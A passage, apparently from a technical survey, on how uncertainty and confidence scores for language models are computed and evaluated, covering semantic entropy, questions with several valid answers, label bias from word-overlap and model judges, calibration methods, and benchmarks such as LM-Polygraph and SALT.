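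Tiejin Chen and colleagues also object that the methods disagree. Using Qwen2.5 32B and a set of science questions, they compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score shared 24% of these questions, semantic entropy and P(True) 15%, and the eigenvalue score and P(True) 37%. Random lists would share 10%. With so little overlap, the choice of method largely determines which answers an operator sends for review. Changing the temperature or the number of samples can also alter the selection.

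A score computed without outside information can still predict correctness. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.825 in Matta and colleagues' test of a reasoning model. It was also well calibrated for the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) explains why high entropy in a model's answers guarantees that the model is often wrong when a question has exactly one right answer. If the answers vary widely, no answer, including the right one, can have a high probability.

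A model can have low entropy over its answers to a question and still be wrong, but its average loss limits how often this can happen. Suppose that on 60% of questions, a model gives one answer at least 95% of the time. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the log loss is at least 3.0. If the average loss over all questions is 0.5, such errors can occur on at most 0.5/3.0, or 17%, of all questions. This is 28% of the questions with confident answers, so at least 72% of the confident answers must be right.

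At an average loss of 1.8 or more, the same calculation gives no guarantee. So agreement is good evidence of correctness on the kinds of question a model usually answers well, but we need graded answers to know which kinds those are. This partly supports the critique's claim that outside evidence is needed.

Tiejin Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate the evidence from AUROC, and that a system is unsafe if it approves even one dangerous falsehood. The results for self-consistent errors support the first point. The second sets a standard that no probability can meet, because answers given with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95% are still wrong one time in twenty. The operator of a trivia service can accept that error rate, but a service that gives drug doses needs a separate check on every answer.

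### What the critics propose

The paper makes proposals about evaluation, system design and the use of outside evidence. For evaluation, it recommends treating an uncertainty score as an alarm, setting the threshold so that the alarm goes off for fewer than 0.1% of correct answers, and measuring the share of errors it catches. With 1,000 correct answers or fewer, this limit allows no false alarms, so the test needs a large dataset.

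The alarm test is also poorly suited to consistent errors. An alarm based on agreement flags the most varied answers first, so a method could improve its result by catching more confabulations and still miss every consistent error. Computing AUROC separately for the most and least certain answers, as the paper suggests, would test for these errors more directly. Testing self-consistent errors on their own, as Tan and colleagues did, is even more direct.

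The paper also recommends averaging AUROC over a range of temperatures or other settings, to discourage researchers from reporting only their best ones. This would show how much a method relies on tuning. But it would penalise sampling methods for failing near temperature 0, where all the samples agree and no such method can work.

The paper recommends that system designers train models to express uncertainty and use conformal prediction. It suggests comparing scores by the size of the answer sets they need to reach the same success rate, because a score that rates false answers highly should need larger sets. This works when a program can list every possible answer. For free text, the set contains only answers the model generated, so a larger set won't help if the model always repeats the same error.

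Checking answers against outside evidence is the most direct way to catch consistent errors. The paper proposes testing scores first on code and mathematics, where a program can verify the result, and then checking individual claims in other texts against search engines, databases or formal proof systems. Manakul and colleagues' experiment supports this approach: comparing GPT-3's passages with Wikipedia worked better than comparing them with other samples. However, checking each answer this way takes more work, and it can't help where no reliable source covers the question.

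### Several right answers

Even a model that makes no errors can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model responds to "Name a prime number below 10" with 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often. The entropy of its answers is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats, the highest possible value for four answers, but every answer is right. If the model gave the same four answers equally often to "What is the smallest prime number?", the entropy would be the same, but three-quarters of the answers would be wrong.

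Researchers describe this difference using two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, such as the existence of several valid answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know. Tomov and colleagues define both by comparing the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution, p\*:

−Σ p\* ln p = −Σ p\* ln p\* + Σ p\* ln(p\*/p)

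The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part. The second, the epistemic part, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. For the prime numbers, assuming that the true distribution for the first question gives each prime the same probability:

| Question | Model's answers | Entropy of the answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Share of right answers |
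|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest prime | 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 25% |
| Any prime below 10 | 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 100% |
| Any prime below 10 | 7 in 97% of samples, the others 1% each | 0.17 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 100% |

The first two rows have the same model distribution, so no formula that uses only this distribution can separate them. Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any distribution over answers.

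The third row shows a limitation of the definition. The model is always right, but it has the highest epistemic uncertainty because it strongly prefers one valid answer. This preference matters only if the frequencies are part of the task, which they are not when a person wants any prime number. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails consider tasks where a model's token probabilities should match the theoretical probabilities of the outcomes. For example, a model that simulates a fair die should give each number one-sixth of the time.

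### How much ambiguity hurts

To test the effect on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed the true distribution of answers to each one. They estimated it from how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer alongside the question's subject, using an entailment model to check the matches. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

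They added such distributions to 468 questions from MAQA, a dataset of questions with multiple answers, and to 2,553 from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. They then measured how often each score was higher for the question with more epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The table averages the results over base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The score in the last row is computed by comparing the answers of all three models, so it has one result for the base versions and one for the tuned versions.

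| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA questions | MAQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| String probability | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Neural network trained on hidden states | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

On the questions with the most evenly spread true distributions, many of the scores tended to indicate more confidence when the model's predictions were worse. This may be because a model that always gives the same answer has low entropy but is far from a spread-out true distribution, as in the third row of the prime-number table.

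These results show that the scores can't measure distance from an estimated answer distribution. Agreement may still help find wrong answers, because a model can be far from the distribution and still be right. It is also uncertain whether the estimated distribution is the right target. Estimates from two other text collections were similar, but the frequency of a fact in Wikipedia need not be the ideal frequency of an answer. For example, a drug that Wikipedia mentions often isn't necessarily the best treatment.

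Goloburda and colleagues tested whether scores can be used to detect wrong answers. They used three versions of each question. One has a single right answer, one has several, and one leaves out information the model needs, so that only a request for clarification counts as correct.

The results use the same rejection scale as before, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Semantic density scores an answer by combining its similarity to other samples with their probabilities.

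| Questions included | Semantic entropy | Semantic density | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 | 0.644 | 0.611 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.392 | 0.262 |
| One right answer, plus unclear questions | 0.444 | 0.427 | 0.422 |
| All three kinds | 0.425 | 0.379 | 0.319 |

All the scores got worse, but they were still much better than random rejection. The decline is surprising for stated percentages, since the existence of other valid answers shouldn't make a given answer less likely to be right. Stated percentages remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but got far worse for Llama 3.3 70B.

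Questions with several right answers can produce too little agreement, but unclear questions can produce too much. The models almost never asked for clarification when a question was unclear. They often settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

### Asking a better question

Sometimes the operator can remove the problem by changing the question. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) asked models for every right answer instead of one. The correct response to the prime-number question is then 2, 3, 5 and 7, and a model that knows all four should give the same set each time.

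Researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, on a dataset of 2,042 questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They drew five responses to each question from each model and measured how closely the responses matched. The average AUROC of this measure was 0.781, almost the same as the 0.787 on separate questions with one answer. For the confidence percentages that the models stated, the average AUROC was 0.594 on the dataset and 0.624 on the single-answer questions.

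The near-random results of Tomov and colleagues on questions from the same source do not necessarily conflict with this finding, because the two studies define the prediction differently. A second valid answer counts as disagreement if the prediction is a single answer, but is part of the prediction if the prediction is the whole set of valid answers. Asking for the set suits questions with a short, definite list of answers, but not a request for a poem or a summary.

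For unclear questions, a program can write several clarified versions and sample answers to each. Hou and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023. It splits the entropy of the combined answers into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within each version + disagreement between versions

Suppose a model is asked, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, and it answers 2017 and 2018 equally often, for a total entropy of 0.69. If it always answers 2017 when asked for the season and 2018 when asked for the year of the game, the entropy for each clarified question is 0. The entire 0.69 then comes from the ambiguity of the original question, and the system should ask the user which meaning they intended. If the model still splits evenly on both clarified questions, the entire 0.69 comes from a lack of knowledge, and the system should look up the answer.

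The split depends on how well the clarified versions cover the possible interpretations. A program that misses the season interpretation will treat a sensible answer as a sign of ignorance. Two interpretations may also have the same answer, which can hide the ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures ambiguity in the interpretations rather than the answers. Neither approach helps with "Name a prime number below 10", which is already clear.

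### Separating valid variety from ignorance

When the question can't be improved, one needs information beyond a single model's answer distribution. A common approach in machine learning is to compare several models, on the theory that models that have learned the true distribution will agree. But if asked for a prime below 10, four models could each always give a different one. Their disagreement would be as high as possible, even though every answer is right and their combined distribution is exactly even across the four primes. In Tomov and colleagues' test, comparing models did no better than chance on the MAQA questions.

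They also tried iterative prompting, a method designed for questions with several answers. It checks how easily misleading text in the prompt changes the model's responses. The method averaged 0.56 on the MAQA questions, about the same as semantic entropy. They conclude that developers should train models to represent uncertainty instead of trying to extract it afterwards.

One such approach, by Johnson and colleagues in 2024, trains a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question. If the model has learned that there are four valid primes, its prediction for the second answer should not change when it is given 3 as the first. If it hasn't learned which of four answers is right, it should then give 3 a higher probability, because the first answer provides new information. The size of the change therefore measures how much the model hasn't learned about the answer. Training requires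 two independent answers to each question, which ordinary text rarely provides.

### Scores that credit several good outputs

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, try to get more from the output distribution itself. They assume that a confident model gives high probability to a few good texts and very little to the rest. They use beam search to find 100 likely texts and compute two scores from their probabilities:

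- The ratio score divides the probability of the most likely text by that of the text in position k, where the user tunes k on graded examples.
- Tail thinness rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, then adds up their squares, Σ p².

Suppose the answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 each have a probability of 0.24 and the fifth most likely answer has 0.01. The ratio of the top answer's probability to the kth answer's is 1 with k = 2, which suggests no confidence, and 24 with k = 5. The ratio can give credit for several valid answers, but only if k is larger than the number of valid answers. A value of k that works for one question may be too small for another.

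Tail thinness does less to solve the problem. Four equally likely answers score 0.25 and a single certain answer scores 1, so valid variety still lowers the score. Tail thinness is the same sum of squares that appears in Lin and colleagues' average-similarity score when answers fall into clean classes, except that each string counts as its own class. Flores and colleagues found that it performed about as well as entropy over strings.

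They fine-tuned two small models, BART Base and Flan-T5 Base, on nine datasets and measured the correlation between each score and the quality of the most likely text. Quality meant word overlap with a reference. Each cell compares the best of seven earlier scores with tail thinness, using the size of the correlation without its sign:

| Task | BART: best earlier score; tail thinness | Flan-T5: best earlier score; tail thinness |
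|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 0.51; 0.65 | 0.46; 0.19 |
| SQuAD questions | 0.39; 0.49 | 0.58; 0.58 |
| HotpotQA questions | 0.24; 0.26 | 0.37; 0.45 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.30; 0.10 | 0.38; 0.03 |

At least one of the new scores beat all the earlier ones on six of the nine datasets for BART and on four for Flan-T5. The new scores did poorly on news summaries, where many different texts can be good. Flores and colleagues suggest that 100 texts may be too few to include merely average summaries.

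Both scores use only the model's output distribution, so four equally likely wrong answers score the same as four equally likely right ones, a limit that Tomov and colleagues proved. The scores can still help to distinguish a model that concentrates its probability on a few texts from one that spreads it over a great many. The evidence that this difference predicts quality comes from two small models trained separately for each task, and may not carry over to today's general-purpose models.

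## How confidence scores are tested

A published AUROC or calibration error depends on the test as well as on the confidence score. Researchers choose which of the model's answers to grade, how to grade it, and which metric to report. Each choice can change which method ranks best.

### Which answer to grade

Farquhar and colleagues grade a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues grade the most common meaning among the samples. These answers can differ because low-temperature decoding favors the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely meaning.

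Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. At temperature 1, its answer begins with "Sydney" 40% of the time, "Canberra" 30% of the time, and "The" 30% of the time. When it begins with "The", it always continues with "capital of Australia is Canberra". Canberra is therefore the most common answer, with a semantic probability of 0.6. But at temperature 0.1, the model answers Sydney about 90% of the time, because the correct answer's probability is divided between two first words.

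Here is that question alongside two others:

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Most common answer | Low-temperature answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 0 | Right | Right |
| 8 wrong, 2 right | 0.50 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6 right, 4 wrong (Australia) | 0.67 | Right | Wrong |

Grading the low-temperature answers gives an AUROC of 1 because the only right answer has the lowest entropy. With the same samples and entropies, grading the most common answers gives an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, because the right answers have entropies of 0 and 0.67 and the wrong one has 0.50.

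The choice also affects calibration, because the confidence of 0.6 belongs to Canberra and Sydney's own share of the samples is only 0.4.

A test should grade the answer that the system will show to users, and the confidence score should describe that same answer. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) grade greedy answers, and one of their scores is the share of ten samples that don't contradict the greedy answer. Lamb and colleagues' results on SQuAD showed that the choice of answer can make a practical difference.

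### Labels based on word overlap

Many tests grade answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision, P, is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall, R, is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score is 2PR/(P + R). Kuhn and colleagues count an answer as correct if this score is above 0.3.

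| Answer | Reference | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1.00 | Correct |
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | 0.29 | Wrong |
| The capital of France is Rome | The capital of France is Paris | 0.83 | Correct |

The second answer fails only because of its five extra words, even though it is right. The third passes because it shares most of its words with the reference, despite being wrong. Scoring by recall alone would accept the second answer, but it would also give full marks to "Paris, Rome or London".

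Labelling that is biased against long answers tends to raise the AUROC of any confidence score with the same bias. Suppose a model gives four answers: a short right one, a long right one, a short wrong one and a long wrong one. A score that only ranks shorter answers above longer ones has an AUROC of 0.5. If the long right answer is mislabelled as wrong, the AUROC of the same score rises to 0.83, because two of the three answers labelled wrong are long.

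Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this effect in real tests. They compared eight uncertainty methods on four question sets and four models, changing only the correctness label. They also used answer length as a score. Length did about as well as the uncertainty methods when the label came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. String probability also favours short answers, so it can benefit from the same bias.

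Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers to find out which labels to trust. Labels from language-model judges matched the human grades most closely. Word-overlap labels depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied with the question set and how wordy the answers were. At a poor threshold, nearly every answer received the same label.

The main judge, Qwen2.5 72B, belongs to the same family as the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the 450 answers, so the agreement might be lower for other pairs of models. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using one model both to compute a confidence score and to grade the answers, because it may make mistakes on the same answers in both roles. The human graders compared each answer with the reference and were told not to use their own knowledge, so an error in the reference would carry over into their labels.

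### Random errors and biased errors

Labelling errors do less harm when they have nothing to do with the confidence score. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives this formula for a label that is wrong at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1, true values of 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.82 and 0.66. The better score still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16.

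The formula applies to tests with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Santilli and colleagues' more general derivation shows that grading errors can lower the measured AUROC more when the numbers are unequal. If 90% of the answers are right and the grader mislabels a random 10% of all answers, half of those labelled wrong are actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.9 is measured as about 0.70.

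When the errors are related to the score, they can also change how the methods rank. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* tests how much a researcher could gain by picking a favourable label. It records how often each method ranks in the top three across question sets, first with the average over several language-model judges and then with whichever label favours that method most.

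| Method | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| String probability of the greedy answer (G-NLL) | 38% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |

With the right choice of label, answer length used as a confidence score ranks in the top three more than half the time. A paper can therefore report a strong result for a weak method even if its calculations are correct.

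The verdicts of language-model judges also vary with the model, the prompt and the random choice of tokens. With a single judge, the measured AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and adding more after about ten brought little further gain. The recommended procedure is to compute the AUROC separately for each judge and average the results.

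### Checking the judge

Ilia and Aziz examined 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and March 2026 by the main association for language-processing research. Of the 61 that used automated labels, only 14 (23%) compared them with human labels. Language-model judges were the most common source of automated labels, used in 26 papers, while 19 papers used word overlap and 14 used exact or approximate matching.

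Ilia and Aziz tested seven confidence and uncertainty scores using labels from both people and automated judges. They had four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, answer 100 questions from each of three sets: trivia, clear factual questions and ambiguous ones. They rated each automated judge by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in finding the answers that people marked correct. They classed judges scoring above 0.7 as good and those below 0.3 as bad.

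For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, they identified the best and the worst score according to the human labels. Averaging the AUROC of these scores over the combinations gives:

| Source of the labels | AUROC of the best score | AUROC of the worst score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good judges | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Medium judges (11 combinations) | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Bad judges | 0.65 | 0.70 |

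With bad judges, the worst score looks better than the best one. Random errors would pull both values towards 0.5, so they can't explain why the worst score improved. Part of the change probably comes from how Ilia and Aziz picked the scores. With only 100 answers per combination, the top score came first partly by luck and would tend to do worse with any new set of labels.

A high F1 score did not guarantee that a judge would rank methods reliably. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 was one of the three best judges by F1, but its errors made the stated percentage look worse than the language-model judges' errors did. Apparently, the model had stated high confidence in many of the right answers that ROUGE-L rejected. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend labelling a small sample by hand and checking whether the judge's labels and the human labels rank the confidence scores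 in the same order.

The human labels also produced an unusual ranking. Five scores came first in at least one combination, and the stated percentage, P(True) and agreement with the samples each came first in three. Semantic entropy never came first. The models and sample sizes are small, so this doesn't overturn larger comparisons, but many of those relied on labels that nobody had checked in this way.

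### Ranking without calibration

About 60% of the papers in Ilia and Aziz's survey report AUROC, which measures only how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a method assigns a confidence of 0.2 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. But the answers scored 0.2 are always right and those scored 0.1 are always wrong, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.45.

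An operator with graded answers can repair this score by replacing 0.2 with 1 and 0.1 with 0. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, as does any conversion that keeps the answers in the same order. A poor ranking is much harder to repair, because rescaling can't improve it without extra information.

### Turning a score into a probability

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) observe in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* that anyone who tests a confidence score before using it already has graded answers. The tester can also use those answers to convert the score.

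The simplest conversion tested is temperature scaling, which adjusts a probability that the model reports for its own answer. The temperature, τ, is applied to this probability and doesn't affect how the model samples text. Temperature scaling converts the probability to odds, raises the odds to the power 1/τ, and converts the result back to a probability. With τ = 2, a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). A program chooses the τ that gives the lowest calibration error on the graded answers.

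Temperature scaling with a positive τ cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right only 40% of the time, temperature scaling can lower the confidence to just above 0.5, but not to 0.4.

Logistic regression is more flexible and also works for scores that aren't probabilities. For an uncertainty score u, it computes

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bu))

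and chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on graded answers. For example, with a = 2 and b = −2, semantic entropies of 0, 0.67 and 1.10 become confidences of 0.88, 0.66 and 0.45.

Mbacke and colleagues combine several scores and add information about similar questions:

1. Divide the graded questions into a training set and a reference set.
2. For each training question, compute the existing scores, such as semantic entropy.
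3. Find the 20 most similar questions in the reference set, using embeddings. Record how similar they are and whether the model answered them correctly.
4. Train a logistic regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict correctness from all these values, and keep the one with the higher AUROC.

The third step adds evidence from the model's record on similar questions, which sampling can't provide. If a model consistently gives wrong answers about minor chess tournaments, its samples may still agree on a new question about one, but its record will lower the confidence.

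They tested the method on three versions of GPT-4.1. For each question, they graded a greedy answer and drew 20 more samples at temperature 1 to compute the sample-based scores. These are the results for the largest version. CommonsenseQA and SciQ are multiple-choice datasets.

| Question set | AUROC: self-reported; sample-based; combined | ECE: self-reported; temperature-scaled; combined |
|---|---|---|
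| CommonsenseQA | 0.743; 0.645; 0.770 | 0.069; 0.023; 0.024 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715; 0.709; 0.774 | 0.322; 0.016; 0.029 |
| SciQ | 0.895; 0.653; 0.911 | 0.021; 0.008; 0.008 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632; 0.769; 0.782 | 0.325; 0.183; 0.040 |

Across all three versions, the combined method ranked answers better than the other two in 11 of 12 combinations, and its calibration error was never above 0.04. Temperature scaling was about as well calibrated on most question sets but was poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, possibly because it can't lower the confidence of overconfident answers below 0.5.

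Much of the combined method's ranking ability on SimpleQA came from the samples. Without the sample-based scores, its AUROC for the largest model fell from 0.782 to 0.667, and its calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.088. This version needs only one answer and one self-rating, so the operator has to weigh the extra computation for 20 samples against the better ranking.

The table shows the best variant of each type of method, which favours types with several variants. Mbacke and colleagues also report no calibration error for the sample-based scores they chose. Those scores aren't probabilities, but they could have included the share of samples that agree.

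The operator has to refit the conversion from scores to probabilities when the questions change, and any errors in the labels carry over to it. If the grader wrongly rejects long answers, the method learns to give them low confidence, and a test that uses the same grader's labels will still show good calibration. The confidence score is the probability that the grader will accept the answer.

### Comparing many methods at once

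Methods are hard to compare across papers because researchers test them in different ways. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, reduce this problem by running nearly 30 methods with the same software. Their eleven tasks cover question answering, translation, summarisation and checking individual claims in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

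The benchmark also tests ways of converting scores to confidence. One divides graded answers into bins by their uncertainty and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence. This gives the number a clear meaning, but all answers in a bin get the same confidence, so any ranking within the bin is lost.

A method's ranking can depend on the kind of question, even when researchers test all the methods with the same software. Goloburda and colleagues used the same library to compare 16 methods. Semantic density ranked first on questions with one right answer but eleventh on questions with several.

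*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* summarises such results with Elo ratings, the rating system designed for chess. Each combination of a model and a dataset counts as a game between two methods, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. A method rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it. The ratings varied by task, and no method was best everywhere. Simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

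### SALT and exact answers to long tasks

One can avoid disputed labels by using tasks whose answers a program can verify. Amit and colleagues apply this idea to long outputs in a benchmark called SALT, whose main analysis uses six kinds of generated task:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, in which every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of another
- predicting the output of a Python function
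- deducing which logical variables are true or false
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner
- listing, in order, all the words of one category in a passage

Each task has exactly one correct output, and the program can generate unlimited new examples, so models can't have memorised them. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They compared scores based on token probabilities with scores the models reported, but the main comparison didn't include scores based on agreement between samples.

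Confidence scores ranked whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, better than single entries. Amit and colleagues also computed AUROC using only pairs of entries from the same output, to test whether a score can locate the errors in that output. For many models, this AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.7. AUROC pooled over all outputs can be high even when a score locates errors poorly within each one, because ranking the entries of easy problems above those of hard ones also raises it.

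The sum of the log probabilities of an entry's tokens was the best score for ranking, and the highest token probability was the best for calibration, though only by a tiny margin. Scores based on token probabilities beat self-reported ones for both ranking and calibration. Converting scores with bins gave the lowest calibration error but made the ranking worse.

Reasoning made the answers more accurate but made the confidence scores worse at ranking right entries above wrong ones. The paper's main text reports an average fall in AUROC of 23.3%, whereas an appendix gives median falls of about 5% for models trained to reason and 2% for ordinary models prompted to reason. It is therefore clearer that AUROC fell than by how much. One possible cause is that the final answer mostly copies what the model has already worked out, so right and wrong entries both get high token probabilities.

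In SALT, when 15% of the earlier entries in a long text were wrong, the next entry was right only about half the time. To test whether the earlier errors were the cause, Amit and colleagues changed entries in partly written DNA sequences and had the model continue. Introducing errors made the next entry less likely to be right, and correcting existing errors made it more likely to be right, but by a smaller amount. The share of errors in the whole preceding text mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten entries. This supports treating the claims in a long answer as dependent when estimating the probability that all of them are right.

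Even an exact label depends on how the output is lined up with the correct answer. SALT compares entries by position, so if a model leaves out one letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter is shifted and matches only by chance. The models got 37.8% of entries right on the DNA task, although the rule for replacing letters is trivial. Amit and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sustaining attention, but shifted positions may account for some of it. Such shifts could also lower the AUROC for single entries, because a model may be justifiably confident in a letter that is labeled wrong. When Amit and colleagues aligned the sequences before grading, accuracy rose, most noticeably on the logic task.

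SALT's tasks resemble tables, code output and other structured text more than ordinary prose. Unlike a SALT answer, a biography can state the same fact in many ways, leave out minor facts, or make a claim too vague to check. Because a SALT answer has only one acceptable wording, the probability of the string is also the probability of its meaning, which removes the main weakness of token probabilities. Their success on SALT therefore doesn't show that token probabilities would beat agreement between samples on biographies or explanations. Even among token-probability scores, the ranking on SALT transferred only partly to other tests with exact answers. The line-level SALT ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking by AUROC on AIME, a mathematics competition, but agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.
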